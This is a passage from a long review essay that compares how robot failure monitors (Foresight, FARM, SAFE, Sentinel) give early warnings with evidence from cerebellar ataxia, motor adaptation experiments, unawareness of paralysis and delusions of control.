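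The memory seems to matter. On a real arm and a second, larger one, the full version reached an AUC between 0.79 and 0.93, while a version that treated each moment separately scored between 0.50 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. On four simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, Foresight had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best other monitor. Neither measure rewards early alarms, so these results show that Foresight can recognize a failed run, but not how much warning it gives.

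Each Foresight check takes 184 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre processor, nearly all of it spent running the world model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this delay may rule out tasks that need fast reactions. The monitor also runs only when the policy proposes a new chunk. One of the real-robot policies carried out 100 steps per chunk, so Foresight could raise an alarm at only about 12 points in each run.

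An early alarm may also be wrong because the robot can still recover. Foresight did poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained it on runs from a policy called ACT and tested it on another, π0.5 (AUC 0.56), but it did well when they trained it on π0.5 and tested it on ACT (0.94). They suggest that π0.5 sometimes corrects itself. For example, it might miss a toy lion, pick up a banana and then go back for the lion. A monitor trained only on policies that fail after missing the lion would stop this run too soon.

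An ordinary world model may already contain some information about failure. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) left a pretrained world model unchanged and trained a small network, with 33,985 parameters, to estimate the risk of failure from the world model's latent states. Before testing it in simulation, they cut all runs of each task to the same length so the network could not use a run's total length as a clue.

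After a quarter of this shortened period, FARM's AUC was 0.75. It rose to 0.82 after three quarters and 0.83 at the end. These figures are better evidence of early warning than an accuracy figure for whole runs, because they show that the latent states of successful and failed runs differ well before the runs end. They do not show that the world model predicts a particular accident, because some starting arrangements may be harder than others and the network could learn to recognize them.

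FARM did much worse on tasks it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.84 on familiar ones. Further training on 35 labelled runs per new task raised this to 0.76. Pei and colleagues also tested it on four sets of real-robot runs, but for three of them they used only the score at the end of the run, when the failure might already be visible. These tests show that the readout can work on real images, but not that it gives a warning in time. FARM takes only 0.23 milliseconds to run, not counting the time the world model needs to produce the latent state.

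Other monitors use the policy's internal features. Liang and colleagues describe one called SAFE, in which a small network turns those features into a running failure score. The features may contain signs of trouble before anything looks wrong, but engineers have to retrain the network for each new policy. SAFE's results also depend heavily on its training labels. When Liu and colleagues tested one version with OpenVLA, training with constant labels gave a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but the average alarm came 93% of the way through a failed run. With rising labels, the average alarm came earlier, at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.69.

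A policy can also be wrong without any sign of uncertainty, for example when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) addresses this with Sentinel, which runs two monitors side by side. The first checks for erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. If a policy plans 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 before replanning, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. The plans are inconsistent if, for example, the old one passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right. Sentinel measures the differences between the overlapping parts, adds them up over the run and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

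The second monitor checks whether the robot is making progress by giving a video of the run to a vision-language model. This is slower, but Agia points out that a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response, whereas erratic movement can break something within moments. Using both monitors also covers failures where the robot does nothing, which simple comparisons of prediction and outcome tend to miss.

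Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures in Agia's simulated and real tasks. That figure does not include false alarms, and the method may not work as well with every policy. When Liu and colleagues applied Sentinel's first monitor alone to π0, it detected 94% of failures but raised an alarm in nearly four out of five successful runs.

### What has to follow an alarm

An alarm can prevent harm only if the robot has time to act on it:

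time from alarm to point of no return > time to respond + time to stop

ReAP's average lead with OpenVLA is 8.1% of a 535-frame run, or about 43 frames. At 20 commands per second, that is about two seconds, which is plenty for most robot arms. But the average includes failures with little or no warning, and the researchers measured the lead from the moment a failure became recognizable in the images. With the bag of sweets, that moment might be the spill, but the yank before it already makes the spill unavoidable. An alarm between the two would count as early but come too late to help.

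False alarms also matter more outside the laboratory, where failures should be rarer. About half of the OpenVLA test runs failed. Suppose that only 50 runs in 1,000 fail, and that ReAP keeps the same detection and false-alarm rates. It would catch about 41 failures and interrupt about 258 runs that would have succeeded, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce the interruptions, but some alarms would come later or not at all.

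Each interruption also leaves the robot partway through a task, where simply stopping may not be safe. An arm holding a full cup may need to keep it level and lower it slowly. The backup policy has to work from whatever state the robot is in when it is interrupted, which may be one its designers never tested.

Pei and colleagues leave this step to future work. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept their alarms from affecting the robot, which made the comparison fair because all the monitors were tested on the same runs. A test of prevention would need to let the alarms stop the robot in some runs but not in others, then count the spills, breakages and injuries in both groups, including any caused by the stops.

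## What cerebellar damage shows about movement prediction

If the cerebellum predicts the effects of movements, people with a damaged cerebellum should still see, feel and move, but should misjudge where their movements are heading. This is roughly what neurologists find. The disorder is called ataxia, a loss of coordination that muscle weakness does not explain. Its core symptom is dysmetria, in which movements overshoot or undershoot their target.

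In a standard test, patients try to touch their own nose. Cabaraux and colleagues describe how the finger sets off in the right direction but goes past the nose and hits the cheek, then swings back and forth a few times before it arrives. People who have lost feeling in the arm can make similar errors, and closing their eyes makes the errors worse. Manto and Mitoma (2025) note in *Cerebellar syndromes* that cerebellar patients often do no worse with their eyes closed.

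Muscle recordings show that when a healthy person bends the elbow quickly, the biceps pulls and then the triceps brakes. The triceps starts before the bending elbow has stretched it, so the nervous system must have timed the braking in advance rather than triggered it by reflex. In patients with cerebellar damage, the biceps switches off late and the triceps starts late. Manto and Mitoma consider the loss of this anticipatory braking the main cause of overshooting.

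### A wrong estimate of the arm's inertia

Bhanpuri, Okamura and Bastian (2014), in *Predicting and correcting ataxia using a model of cerebellar function*, suggested that the patient's brain misjudges the arm's inertia, its resistance to speeding up or slowing down. They modelled the single-joint reaches of 10 patients and found that such a misjudgement could explain the bias in the patients' movements. They also produced similar errors in 11 healthy people, and they improved the patients' accuracy by using a robotic exoskeleton to apply forces tailored to each person. Being able to both produce and reduce the errors is stronger evidence than a good fit alone.

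Underestimating inertia causes overshoot and overestimating it causes undershoot, according to Lawrenson, Bares and colleagues (2018), in *The mystery of the cerebellum*. A calculation of the braking phase shows why. An arm with inertia I, turning at speed ω against a braking torque τ, stops after

stopping angle = I·ω² / (2τ)

Suppose the elbow has to bend 30 degrees and the brain expects braking to take the last 10. If the arm's inertia is 25% higher than the brain's estimate, braking takes 12.5 degrees and the arm stops at 32.5. At half the speed, the overshoot would be about 0.6 degrees, which fits the observation that dysmetria is worst in fast movements. Attaching a weight to the arm should also increase the overshoot if the brain does not allow for the weight, and Lawrenson and colleagues report that the overshoot does increase.

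The calculation assumes that the arm reaches its usual speed before it brakes. If the brain fixed both the push and the braking in advance, underestimating the inertia would make both too weak, and the arm would cover only 80% of the distance, stopping at 24 degrees. Underestimated inertia therefore causes overshoot only if something, such as feedback about speed, makes up for the weak push. The late triceps activity does suggest that these movements fail during braking.

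### Following an unpredictable target

Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve reaching*, tested whether patients also have trouble using feedback. They compared 11 patients with 11 healthy people of similar age. Each participant's arm rested in a robotic exoskeleton that let only the elbow move, under a screen that hid the arm. A white dot showed the position of the fingertip, and participants tried to keep it on a moving green dot. The green dot's path combined 15 sine waves, with frequencies from one cycle every ten seconds to more than two cycles a second, so participants could not easily predict where it would go next.

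In some trials, the white dot moved 35% less or 35% more than the fingertip, and the researchers did not tell participants. Both groups partly compensated, moving about 25% further when the dot moved too little and about 17% less when it moved too much. Full compensation would have been 54% further and 26% less. The groups did not differ significantly, though a difference in how strongly they adjusted came close (p = 0.07). With 11 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest impairment.

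The patients' timing was clearly worse. In 73% of comparisons, the patient lagged further behind the target than the matched healthy person did. The gap widened at higher frequencies, as expected if the delay were fixed. A delay of 0.15 seconds is 1.5% of a ten-second cycle but 17% of a 0.87-second cycle.

Zimmet and colleagues fitted both groups with a simple model:

hand speed = k · [g · target(t − T₁) − hand(t − T₂)]

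Here k is the strength of the correction and g is the share of the target's movement that the person tries to follow. T₁ is the delay in seeing the target, and T₂ is the delay in knowing the position of one's own hand. The table gives the range across the four best versions of the model.

| | Healthy people | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of correction, k (per second) | 2.5–2.8 | 2.5–2.8 |
| Share of target movement followed, g | 0.39–0.42 | 0.37–0.40 |
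| Delay in seeing the target, T₁ | 141–147 ms | 181–211 ms |
| Delay in locating the hand, T₂ | 0 ms | 141–183 ms |

A Smith predictor would explain how healthy people showed zero delay in responding to their own hand's position, even though their nerves take time to carry signals. The brain would use a prediction of the hand's present position instead of waiting for feedback. Healthy people still took about 145 milliseconds to respond to the target, because a model of their own arm could not predict where the target would go. The patients behaved as though they had no Smith predictor. Zimmet and colleagues suggest that everyone may depend on the same delayed visual feedback, and that healthy people's predictions hide the delay.

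The patients may have kept some ability to predict. In two of the four versions, their T₂ was shorter than their T₁, which suggests they did not rely on vision alone. The researchers also point out that other types of predictor could explain the healthy group's results.

Delay alone does not seem to explain large overshoots. For a stationary target, the model reduces to the delayed-feedback equation given earlier, in which overshoot begins when the correction strength times the delay exceeds about 0.37. For the patients, this product was between 0.38 and 0.48, which would make the hand overshoot by less than 3%. This is only a rough guide because the model leaves out the arm's mass, but it suggests that something besides delay contributes to dysmetria, such as a wrong estimate of inertia.

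In a second experiment, the target followed a single regular wave. Healthy people could now anticipate its movement and tracked it with little lag, and 10 of the 11 did better than their matched patient. Patients kept up only with the two slowest waves, which a person could follow by sight alone. The patients may therefore have had trouble predicting the target's movement in addition to their own.

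### Helping patients by changing what they see

Zimmet and colleagues then tried to use the patients' visual control to make their reaches more accurate. Twelve patients bent the elbow by 30 degrees to reach a stationary target, while the robot shifted the white dot according to the arm's acceleration:

displayed angle = elbow angle + kₐ · elbow acceleration

A negative kₐ helps someone who overshoots. While the arm brakes, its acceleration is negative, so the added term is positive and the dot appears ahead of the fingertip. The patient sees the dot reach the target early and stops sooner. A kₐ of −0.0025 seconds squared suited one patient. With that value, the dot would be 2.5 degrees ahead when the arm brakes at 1,000 degrees per second squared.

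When the researchers adjusted kₐ for each patient, the arm first stopped closer to the target than before, whether the patient had overshot or undershot. Positive values, which advance the visual feedback in phase, helped patients who undershot, while those who overshot needed feedback that lagged in phase. The paper's summary describes only the phase advance.

The altered dot gave patients misleading feedback that happened to offset their error. It changed healthy people's reaches in the same way, so the method did not depend on repairing the patients' predictions. The method also did not address the variability of the patients' movements, and some patients still swung around the target after the first stop.

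These results suggest that patients can see and correct their errors only once the errors have begun. They don't establish that misjudged inertia is the whole cause. Zimmet and colleagues warn that the theory may not explain dysmetria when several joints move together, as they do in most everyday reaches. They base this on an earlier experiment in which weights on patients' limbs did not help.

### Learning from prediction errors

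The brain can also use a prediction error to improve the next movement. Researchers often study this by rotating the path of a cursor relative to the hand's movement. If the cursor always moves 20 degrees to the left of the hand's direction, people gradually learn to reach further to the right. When the rotation ends, they miss to the right for a while, which shows that they had not simply been correcting each reach as they made it.

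In *Sensory Prediction Errors Drive Cerebellum-Dependent Adaptation of Reaching*, Tseng, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2007) asked whether the brain learns from the sensory prediction error itself or from the corrective movement that follows, by building that correction into the next command. Seven patients with cerebellar damage and seven healthy people reached for targets with a 20-degree rotation. In one task, they shot quickly through the target, with no time to correct. In the other, they had to stop on the target and could correct their path on the way.

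Healthy people adapted equally well in both tasks. After each reach, they changed their direction by about 20% of the error, while patients changed theirs by about 4%. If nothing else limited learning, the error after n reaches would be

error = 20° · (1 − B)ⁿ

where B is the adaptation rate. After ten reaches, a healthy person would have about 2 degrees of error left and a patient about 13. In reality, both groups levelled off before they had fully adapted, and the patients levelled off sooner.

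The patients were poor at correcting a reach in progress. Their corrections typically began after 385 milliseconds, compared with 300 for healthy people, and followed a less direct path. Yet their deficit in adaptation was the same whether or not the task allowed corrections. If the brain learned from the corrections, the deficit should have been larger in the task that allowed them. Patients with more severe ataxia also adapted more slowly, though the groups were small. Tseng and colleagues conclude that prediction errors drive this learning and that the cerebellum uses them to update a forward model.

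If that is right, cerebellar damage both makes predictions less accurate and weakens the process that would normally correct them. The four-legged robot that lost part of a leg was able to revise its body model because the damage left its learning program intact.

Brain imaging gives weaker support. *The role of the cerebellum in adaptation* (Johnson, Belyk and colleagues, 2019) combined 36 studies that altered what people saw or heard of their own actions. Only half reported activity in the cerebellum, and the location varied. Studies in which people adapted to a lasting change reported cerebellar activity more often. The scans may miss the nerve signals that carry the error, so the absence of detected activity is not strong evidence against a role for the cerebellum.

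### When adaptation makes performance worse

Reducing a prediction error doesn't always help a person reach the goal. Mazzoni and Krakauer showed this in a 2006 experiment, which *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* describes. They rotated the cursor 45 degrees anticlockwise and told one group to compensate by aiming 45 degrees clockwise of the target. *Contributions of implicit and explicit memories to sensorimotor adaptation of movement extent* explains that this was easy because the targets were 45 degrees apart, so participants could aim at the next target clockwise.

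The strategy worked almost perfectly at first. But as participants continued, their errors grew, and they adapted as much as people who had received no strategy. This was probably because the cursor kept landing 45 degrees from where they were aiming. Even when it hit the target, the prediction error was large, and an automatic process kept correcting for it. Once that process had shifted the hand by 10 degrees, a person aiming 45 degrees clockwise would move 55 degrees clockwise, and the cursor would miss the target by 10 degrees.

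Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, found that with longer practice, participants changed their strategy to offset the drift. In the example, they would need to aim only 35 degrees clockwise. To adjust their aim, participants had to notice that the cursor was missing the target, which is a different error from the one that drove the automatic process.

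Researchers have disputed how rigid that process is. Some experiments suggested that people learn less from errors that vary a lot, as though the brain discounted an unreliable signal. Wang, Avraham and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation*, offer a simpler explanation. The response grows in proportion to small errors but levels off for large ones, and variable conditions contain more large errors. A constant adaptation rate, like the one in the formula above, is therefore only an approximation.

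### What the error changes

On the traditional account, a prediction error updates the forward model, and the brain then uses the improved model to choose better commands. Haith and Krakauer once argued that this was probably the main mechanism of adaptation. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) argued instead that the error directly updates the control policy, the brain's rule for turning a goal into a motor command.

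Both accounts predict that people will improve when the cursor is rotated, so they are hard to tell apart with that task. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore used mirror-reversed feedback, for which the accounts make opposite predictions. If a person reaches directly toward a target 10 degrees to the right of the mirror line, the cursor appears 10 degrees to the left of the line and misses the target by 20 degrees.

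- Updating the policy directly makes the error worse. The cursor is too far left, so the person moves the hand further right, as would normally be correct. With an adaptation rate of 20%, the hand moves to 14 degrees right, the cursor to 14 degrees left, and the error grows to 24 degrees.
- A forward model that learned the reversal would predict that moving the hand left sends the cursor right. The person could use this prediction to reach 10 degrees to the left and hit the target.

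People's automatic adaptation increased their errors, as direct policy updating predicts. Wilterson and Taylor (2021) similarly report, in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, that automatic adaptation was still limited after five days of practice and did not suit a mirror reversal. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* (2021) separated automatic adaptation from conscious strategies, which might have interfered with it, and found that the adaptation still went the wrong way.

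The mirror result counts against a forward model only if that model can learn a reversal. Suppose it can learn only that the cursor lands at some fixed angle from the hand. After the first reach, it might predict that the cursor will land 4 degrees left of the hand. To put the cursor 10 degrees right, the person would then reach 14 degrees right, exactly as under direct policy updating. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a flexible forward model that guides the choice of commands, but weaker evidence against a more limited one.

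Other experiments suggest that adaptation does involve a prediction based on motor commands. In Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, participants pushed on a fixed handle to move a cursor along a rotated path, which they had been told to ignore. They adapted even though the hand never moved, so the brain had no hand movement to compare with the cursor. A prediction based on the command is a natural explanation, but that prediction may only supply the error that then changes the policy.

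In *Mechanisms of sensorimotor adaptation in a hierarchical state feedback control model* (2023), Kim, Gaines and colleagues built this combination into a computer model of speech. They raised the frequency of a resonance that distinguishes vowels in the model's auditory feedback. People who hear their own vowels altered this way shift their speech in the opposite direction. When prediction errors updated only the model's forward predictions, its speech hardly changed. The resonance moved by about 5 hertz over the whole experiment in one version and not at all in another. The model adapted realistically only when the errors changed how it represented its controller's task.

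That result depends partly on how the researchers connected the model. In the version that did not adapt at all, the updated prediction had no direct effect on the commands, so it could not have changed the speech. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other models do adapt by updating a forward model, because those models use it to choose commands.

In *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning*, Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2025) left out the separate forward model. They trained a network to steer a simulated hand using position errors that arrived 120 milliseconds late. When they rotated the feedback by 30 degrees, the network corrected its path during each movement. A learning rule used the same errors to adjust the network's connections, and over many trials the network began to set off in the right direction. The changes in its activity peaked twice, early and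 late in the movement, and the researchers found a similar pattern in the motor cortex of two monkeys. These results show that a brain could adapt without a separate forward model, but the same pattern might also arise in a brain that has one.

Some researchers think both accounts misidentify the error. In *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose that seeing the cursor shifts where people feel their hand is, and that adaptation brings the felt position back to the target. Adaptation may also involve more than one process. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue that automatic adaptation has separate parts for choosing an action and carrying it out, which could explain why experiments have seemed to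 conflict.

### Guiding a movement and refusing one

The dispute is about how people improve from one movement to the next. Even if errors update the policy directly, the brain could still use a forward model to guide a movement under way. The late braking and the lag in tracking are evidence that it does, and the mirror experiments do not contradict this. Together, the patient studies are good evidence that the cerebellum helps people act on where the arm is now, before delayed feedback arrives.

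The tracking and reaching experiments provide much less evidence about vetoing a movement, because participants had to move on every trial and a miss did no harm. To test vetoing, researchers would let participants decline a reach that was likely to knock something over, then compare how often patients and healthy people made the right choice. Patients might do badly because they can't predict the overshoot, or they might do well because they remember past accidents and don't need to simulate the movement. Separately, some patients with paralysis do not recognize their own movement failures.

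Moving slowly can limit the harm from a patient's wrong prediction, as it can with a robot arm. Cabaraux and colleagues note that ataxic movements are typically slow, though the slowness may be partly a symptom rather than a precaution. In the earlier example, a patient whose fingertip is 40 centimetres from the elbow would overshoot by about 1.7 centimetres at full speed and 0.4 centimetres at half speed. If a glass stood one centimetre behind the target, only the full-speed reach would hit it.

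## Unawareness of paralysis and delusions of control

Some people with a paralysed arm insist that they can move it. Some people with schizophrenia can move normally but feel that someone else is controlling their movements. Researchers have tried to explain both conditions as failures in predicting a movement or in comparing the prediction with the result. The paralysed patients are especially relevant to robots because they keep believing they can move the arm despite obvious evidence that they can't. But healthy people also overlook a surprising amount about their own movements.

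### Corrections that people don't notice

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to trace lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a computer's image of the line instead. On some trials the computer tilted the image by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, and participants consistently steered the hand the other way to make the line look straight. But when the researchers asked which way the hand had moved, participants grossly underestimated how far it had veered, and only 4 of the 13 answered in the correct direction. They also did poorly when they answered by drawing the direction with their eyes closed, so the difficulty was not just in putting it into words.

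Later experiments used larger tilts to find the limit. In *Modulation of Motor Awareness* (Salatino, Sarasso and colleagues, 2023), 14 people consistently noticed the tilt only once it reached about 14 degrees. On a 20-centimetre line, that puts the hand about 5 centimetres to the side of where it appears to be. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, report that earlier studies found limits between 6.5 and 15 degrees. Their own participants, who used a joystick, accepted the path on the screen as their own about half the time even when it was off by 27 degrees.

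The limit varies partly with what else people have seen. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (Preston and Newport, 2014) describes an experiment with only two conditions, true feedback and a 4-degree deviation. People accepted the deviated movement as their own less than half the time. When Preston and Newport mixed in deviations of up to 12 degrees, people accepted the 4-degree one 86% of the time.

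Whether people notice an error also depends on whether the movement reaches its goal. Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, describe a tracking task in which researchers changed the sensitivity of a joystick between sessions. Moving the cursor 20 centimetres took from 6 to 24 centimetres of joystick movement, and none of the 13 participants noticed the change. When a force suddenly pushes the hand off course, people miss the target and realize that something is wrong. If the force builds up gradually to the same strength, they keep hitting the target and notice nothing. Carota and colleagues conclude that people are mainly aware of what they intend to do, and that they notice an error only when the motor system can't correct it.

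An error that people don't report may still affect their judgement, though. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021) had 31 people steer a cursor whose path was off by about 20 degrees on most trials. After each movement, participants said whether they had noticed a deviation and how confident they were. They missed about a third of the deviations, but the further the cursor had strayed on those trials, the less confident they were that there had been no deviation. Their confidence ratings therefore contained information that their yes-or-no answers lacked. A robot monitor that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm" discards the same kind of information.

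### Feeling a movement that didn't happen

People can know that they are moving without any sensation from the limb. Carota and colleagues describe a patient, GL, who had lost this sensation but still knew when she was bending her finger. She did not know whether it was bending as she intended. This suggests that the command and the predicted movement are enough for people to feel that they are moving, but that they need their senses to confirm it.

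In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) applied small electric currents to the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward and helps prepare movements, made patients' limbs or mouths move, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

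One reading is that parietal stimulation created a prediction without a movement, while premotor stimulation created a movement that the brain had not predicted. However, Christensen, Lundbye-Jensen and colleagues (2010) report results that do not fit this division in *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*. They blocked the nerves in healthy volunteers' arms with a tight cuff, then applied magnetic pulses to the brain. Pulses over the premotor cortex made people feel that the numb, motionless arm was moving, while pulses over the parietal cortex had much less effect. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the parietal site was only a control, placed as far back on the head as the equipment allowed, and may have missed the area that Desmurget and colleagues stimulated.

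A third experiment suggests that the premotor cortex helps detect when a planned movement fails. In Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients undergoing brain surgery kept turning a handle and said "OK" or "stop" to report whether they were moving correctly. Electrical stimulation of either the premotor cortex or the main touch area stopped the hand. Patients always noticed that it had stopped when the touch area was stimulated, but during premotor stimulation they reported that they were still moving correctly in 8 of 9 trials. Four other patients answered just after the stimulation ended, and all said they had kept moving.

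Unlike the patients in the 2009 experiment, these patients were trying to move, so their brains should have had a prediction to compare with the motionless hand. The comparison seems to have failed, or its result did not reach awareness. The experiment had few trials and no catch trials to check that patients were answering carefully. But if they had been saying "OK" out of habit, they should also have said it when the researchers stimulated the touch area.

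### Claiming to move a paralysed arm

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often caused by a stroke. Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia are unaware of this paralysis, or deny it. The condition usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. Carota and colleagues describe a doctor asking one such patient to clap. The patient moved the right hand to the middle of the body, as if to meet the left one, and insisted that this was clapping.

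Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, found that estimates of how common unawareness of paralysis is ranged from under 20% to over 50% of the patients studied. The range is wide partly because many patients regain awareness within three months. Until they do, the false belief can be dangerous. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, note that these patients fall more often than other stroke patients.

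Some patients nevertheless behave as though they knew about the paralysis. Fornia and colleagues give the example of a person who denies the paralysis but grips a bottle between the legs to open it with one hand. A patient's statements may therefore be a poor guide to what the rest of the brain has registered.

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients never form an intention to move the paralysed arm. The brain therefore expects no movement, and the arm's stillness matches that expectation. As Heilman put it, "there will be no discord that leads to discovery" (quoted in Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*). The kitchen robots that got stuck pose the same problem for a monitor that checks only for prediction errors.

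Heilman's account explains patients who don't mention their paralysis better than it explains the patient who claimed to be clapping. Salatino and colleagues cite evidence that when patients believe they are moving both hands, the imagined movement of the paralysed hand changes the timing and path of the healthy one. This suggests the brain has planned a real movement.

Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed instead that these patients do intend to move, that they feel the arm moving because their brains predict the result, and that they lack the sensory feedback that would correct this impression. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in 2008 by showing patients a lifelike false hand in place of their own. Sometimes patients planned to move the hand themselves, and sometimes they expected an experimenter to move it. Patients with anosognosia felt an illusory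 movement only when they had planned it themselves. The study included only four patients with anosognosia and four who were aware of their paralysis, but the result is hard to explain if patients with anosognosia never intend to move, or if they simply can't see that a hand is still.

### Why the mismatch might not get through

If the prediction is intact, something must prevent the motionless arm from contradicting it. Preston and Newport discuss several explanations:

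| Explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The brain ignores the mismatch, perhaps because the patient pays little attention to the left side (a condition called neglect) | Some patients have neglect without anosognosia, and others have anosognosia without neglect |
| The stroke has destroyed the mechanism that compares prediction and feedback, as Anna Berti and colleagues proposed | Many patients regain awareness within weeks |
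| The comparison still works, but a mismatch must be much larger than usual to reach awareness | The direct evidence comes from one patient |

That patient, GG, was unaware that his left arm was paralysed, and also unaware of errors he made with his healthy right arm. When the researchers shifted what he saw of his right hand, he made crude corrections, including large second movements towards the target, but he never reported that anything was wrong. His brain must have detected the mismatch to correct for it, so the comparison was at least partly working.

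Preston and Newport suggested that brain damage makes signals about movement noisier, which raises the threshold for noticing an error. They tested this on 22 healthy people. In one condition, participants made 80 reaches while a cursor veered randomly by up to 10 degrees to either side. In the other, the cursor followed the hand exactly. On each of 56 further reaches, participants then judged whether the cursor showed their own movement or one the computer had altered.

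After the noisy training, participants accepted 68.7% of the movements as their own, compared with 62.9% after accurate training. They reached equally accurately in both conditions, so better aim does not explain the difference. The effect did not vary clearly with the size of the deviation, which fits a general shift towards answering "self". A higher threshold would produce such a shift, but participants may instead have become more willing to answer "self" without any change in what they noticed. A rise of about six percentage points is also a much weaker effect than failing to notice that an arm has not moved at all.

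### When a noticed failure doesn't change the belief

A patient might notice a failed movement and still not conclude that the arm is paralysed. Kirsch and colleagues studied this in 26 people with paralysis after a right-sided stroke, 11 of whom had anosognosia. Patients rated how well they could perform everyday two-handed actions, tried them, rated how the attempt had gone, and then rated how well they could perform them in future. The researchers placed the objects on the patient's left in one round and on the right in another, because neglect makes events on the left easier to miss.

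Their analysis treated each failure as evidence that should change the patient's belief:

new belief = old belief + K · (observed result − old belief)

K is the weight given to the evidence, as in the Kalman filter described earlier. It depends on precision, a measure of how reliable each source of information seems:

K = precision of evidence / (precision of evidence + precision of old belief)

Suppose a patient rates their ability at 10 out of 10 and then rates the attempt at 2. If K is 0.8, the new rating is 3.6. If K is 0.1, the new rating is 9.2, and after five such failures it would still be about 6.7.

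Neglect seemed to affect how much an error changed patients' beliefs about what they could do in future, but not whether they recognized the error during the attempt. A patient might admit failing to open a jar but still expect to open the next one. Patients who had more difficulty updating their beliefs tended to have damage in and around a network that directs attention to important events. The evidence is limited because each patient did the task only once on each side, and the researchers had to estimate precision from tests of neglect and ratings of confidence.

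Robots can have a similar problem. If engineers freeze a world model's parameters before deployment, a monitor can detect every failed lift while the model keeps predicting that the next one will succeed. Detecting an error makes future predictions safer only if something changes the model or restricts how the robot uses it.

Other causes probably contribute to anosognosia. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a theory that people do not feel a loss of sensation directly and have to infer it from what happens to them, which is harder when their thinking is impaired. Psychological denial may also protect some patients from distress. Neither explains every case, because some patients with normal sensation are unaware of their paralysis, and denial alone does not explain why the condition is more common after damage to the right side of the brain. Langer and Bogousslavsky suggest that several causes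 may work together.

### Delusions of control and the force-matching task

In a delusion of control, a person makes a movement but feels that someone else is causing it. One theory traces the delusion to how the brain handles the sensations it expects from the person's own movements. The brain normally weakens these sensations. This effect, called sensory attenuation, helps explain why people can't tickle themselves.

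Shergill and colleagues measured attenuation with a force-matching task. A device presses on a person's finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the same force. In one condition they press on the finger directly with the other hand, and in the other they control a robot that does the pressing. Healthy people press harder when they do it directly. Their own press feels weaker than it is, so they add force until it feels like the original. If attenuation removes a fraction a of the sensation, the force they apply is

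applied force = original force / (1 − a)

If the original force is 2 newtons, a person whose brain removes 30% of the sensation would press with about 2.9 newtons, compared with about 2.2 if it removed only 10%.

Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) report in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that people with schizophrenia tend to be more accurate at this task. This is informative because medication, long illness and poor concentration would be expected to make people worse at a task. Those factors could still have some influence. Joseph, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* abnormal movements even in patients who have never taken antipsychotic drugs, and these might affect how patients press.

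A common explanation is that people with these delusions predict the sensations from their movements poorly. A vague or inaccurate prediction leaves more of the sensation unexplained, so the movement seems to have an outside cause. Asimakidou, Job and Kilteni (2022), in *The positive dimension of schizotypy is associated with a reduced attenuation*, looked for a milder version of this problem in 100 healthy people. A questionnaire measured traits such as unusual beliefs and perceptual experiences. Participants then compared the strength of taps on the left index finger, some of which they triggered by tapping a sensor with the other hand.

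On average, a tap of 2 newtons felt between 0.1 and 0.2 newtons weaker when participants triggered it themselves. This reduction was smaller in people with more of the unusual traits (a correlation of −0.26). They were also worse at judging small differences in the strength of taps they had triggered (a correlation of 0.34 between the traits and the smallest detectable difference). For taps that the machine delivered on its own, that correlation was only 0.11 and could easily be due to chance. This supports the idea of a specific problem with predicting one's own touch, but the relationships are weak, and the participants did not have delusions.

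The findings also explain how someone can be more accurate but less precise. With little attenuation, a person's presses would be close to the right force on average, but they could still vary a lot from one press to the next if the person's prediction were imprecise.

### Active inference

Brown and colleagues think comparing prediction and sensation can't fully explain why self-produced touch feels weak. The brain uses prediction errors to revise what it perceives, and it is not obvious why a small error should make a touch feel faint. Sensation can also weaken when a movement fails to produce the expected touch, which should create a large error. And people are less sensitive to taps from an experimenter while they are moving, even though their own motor commands give no information about those taps. This loss can begin up to 400 milliseconds before the movement.

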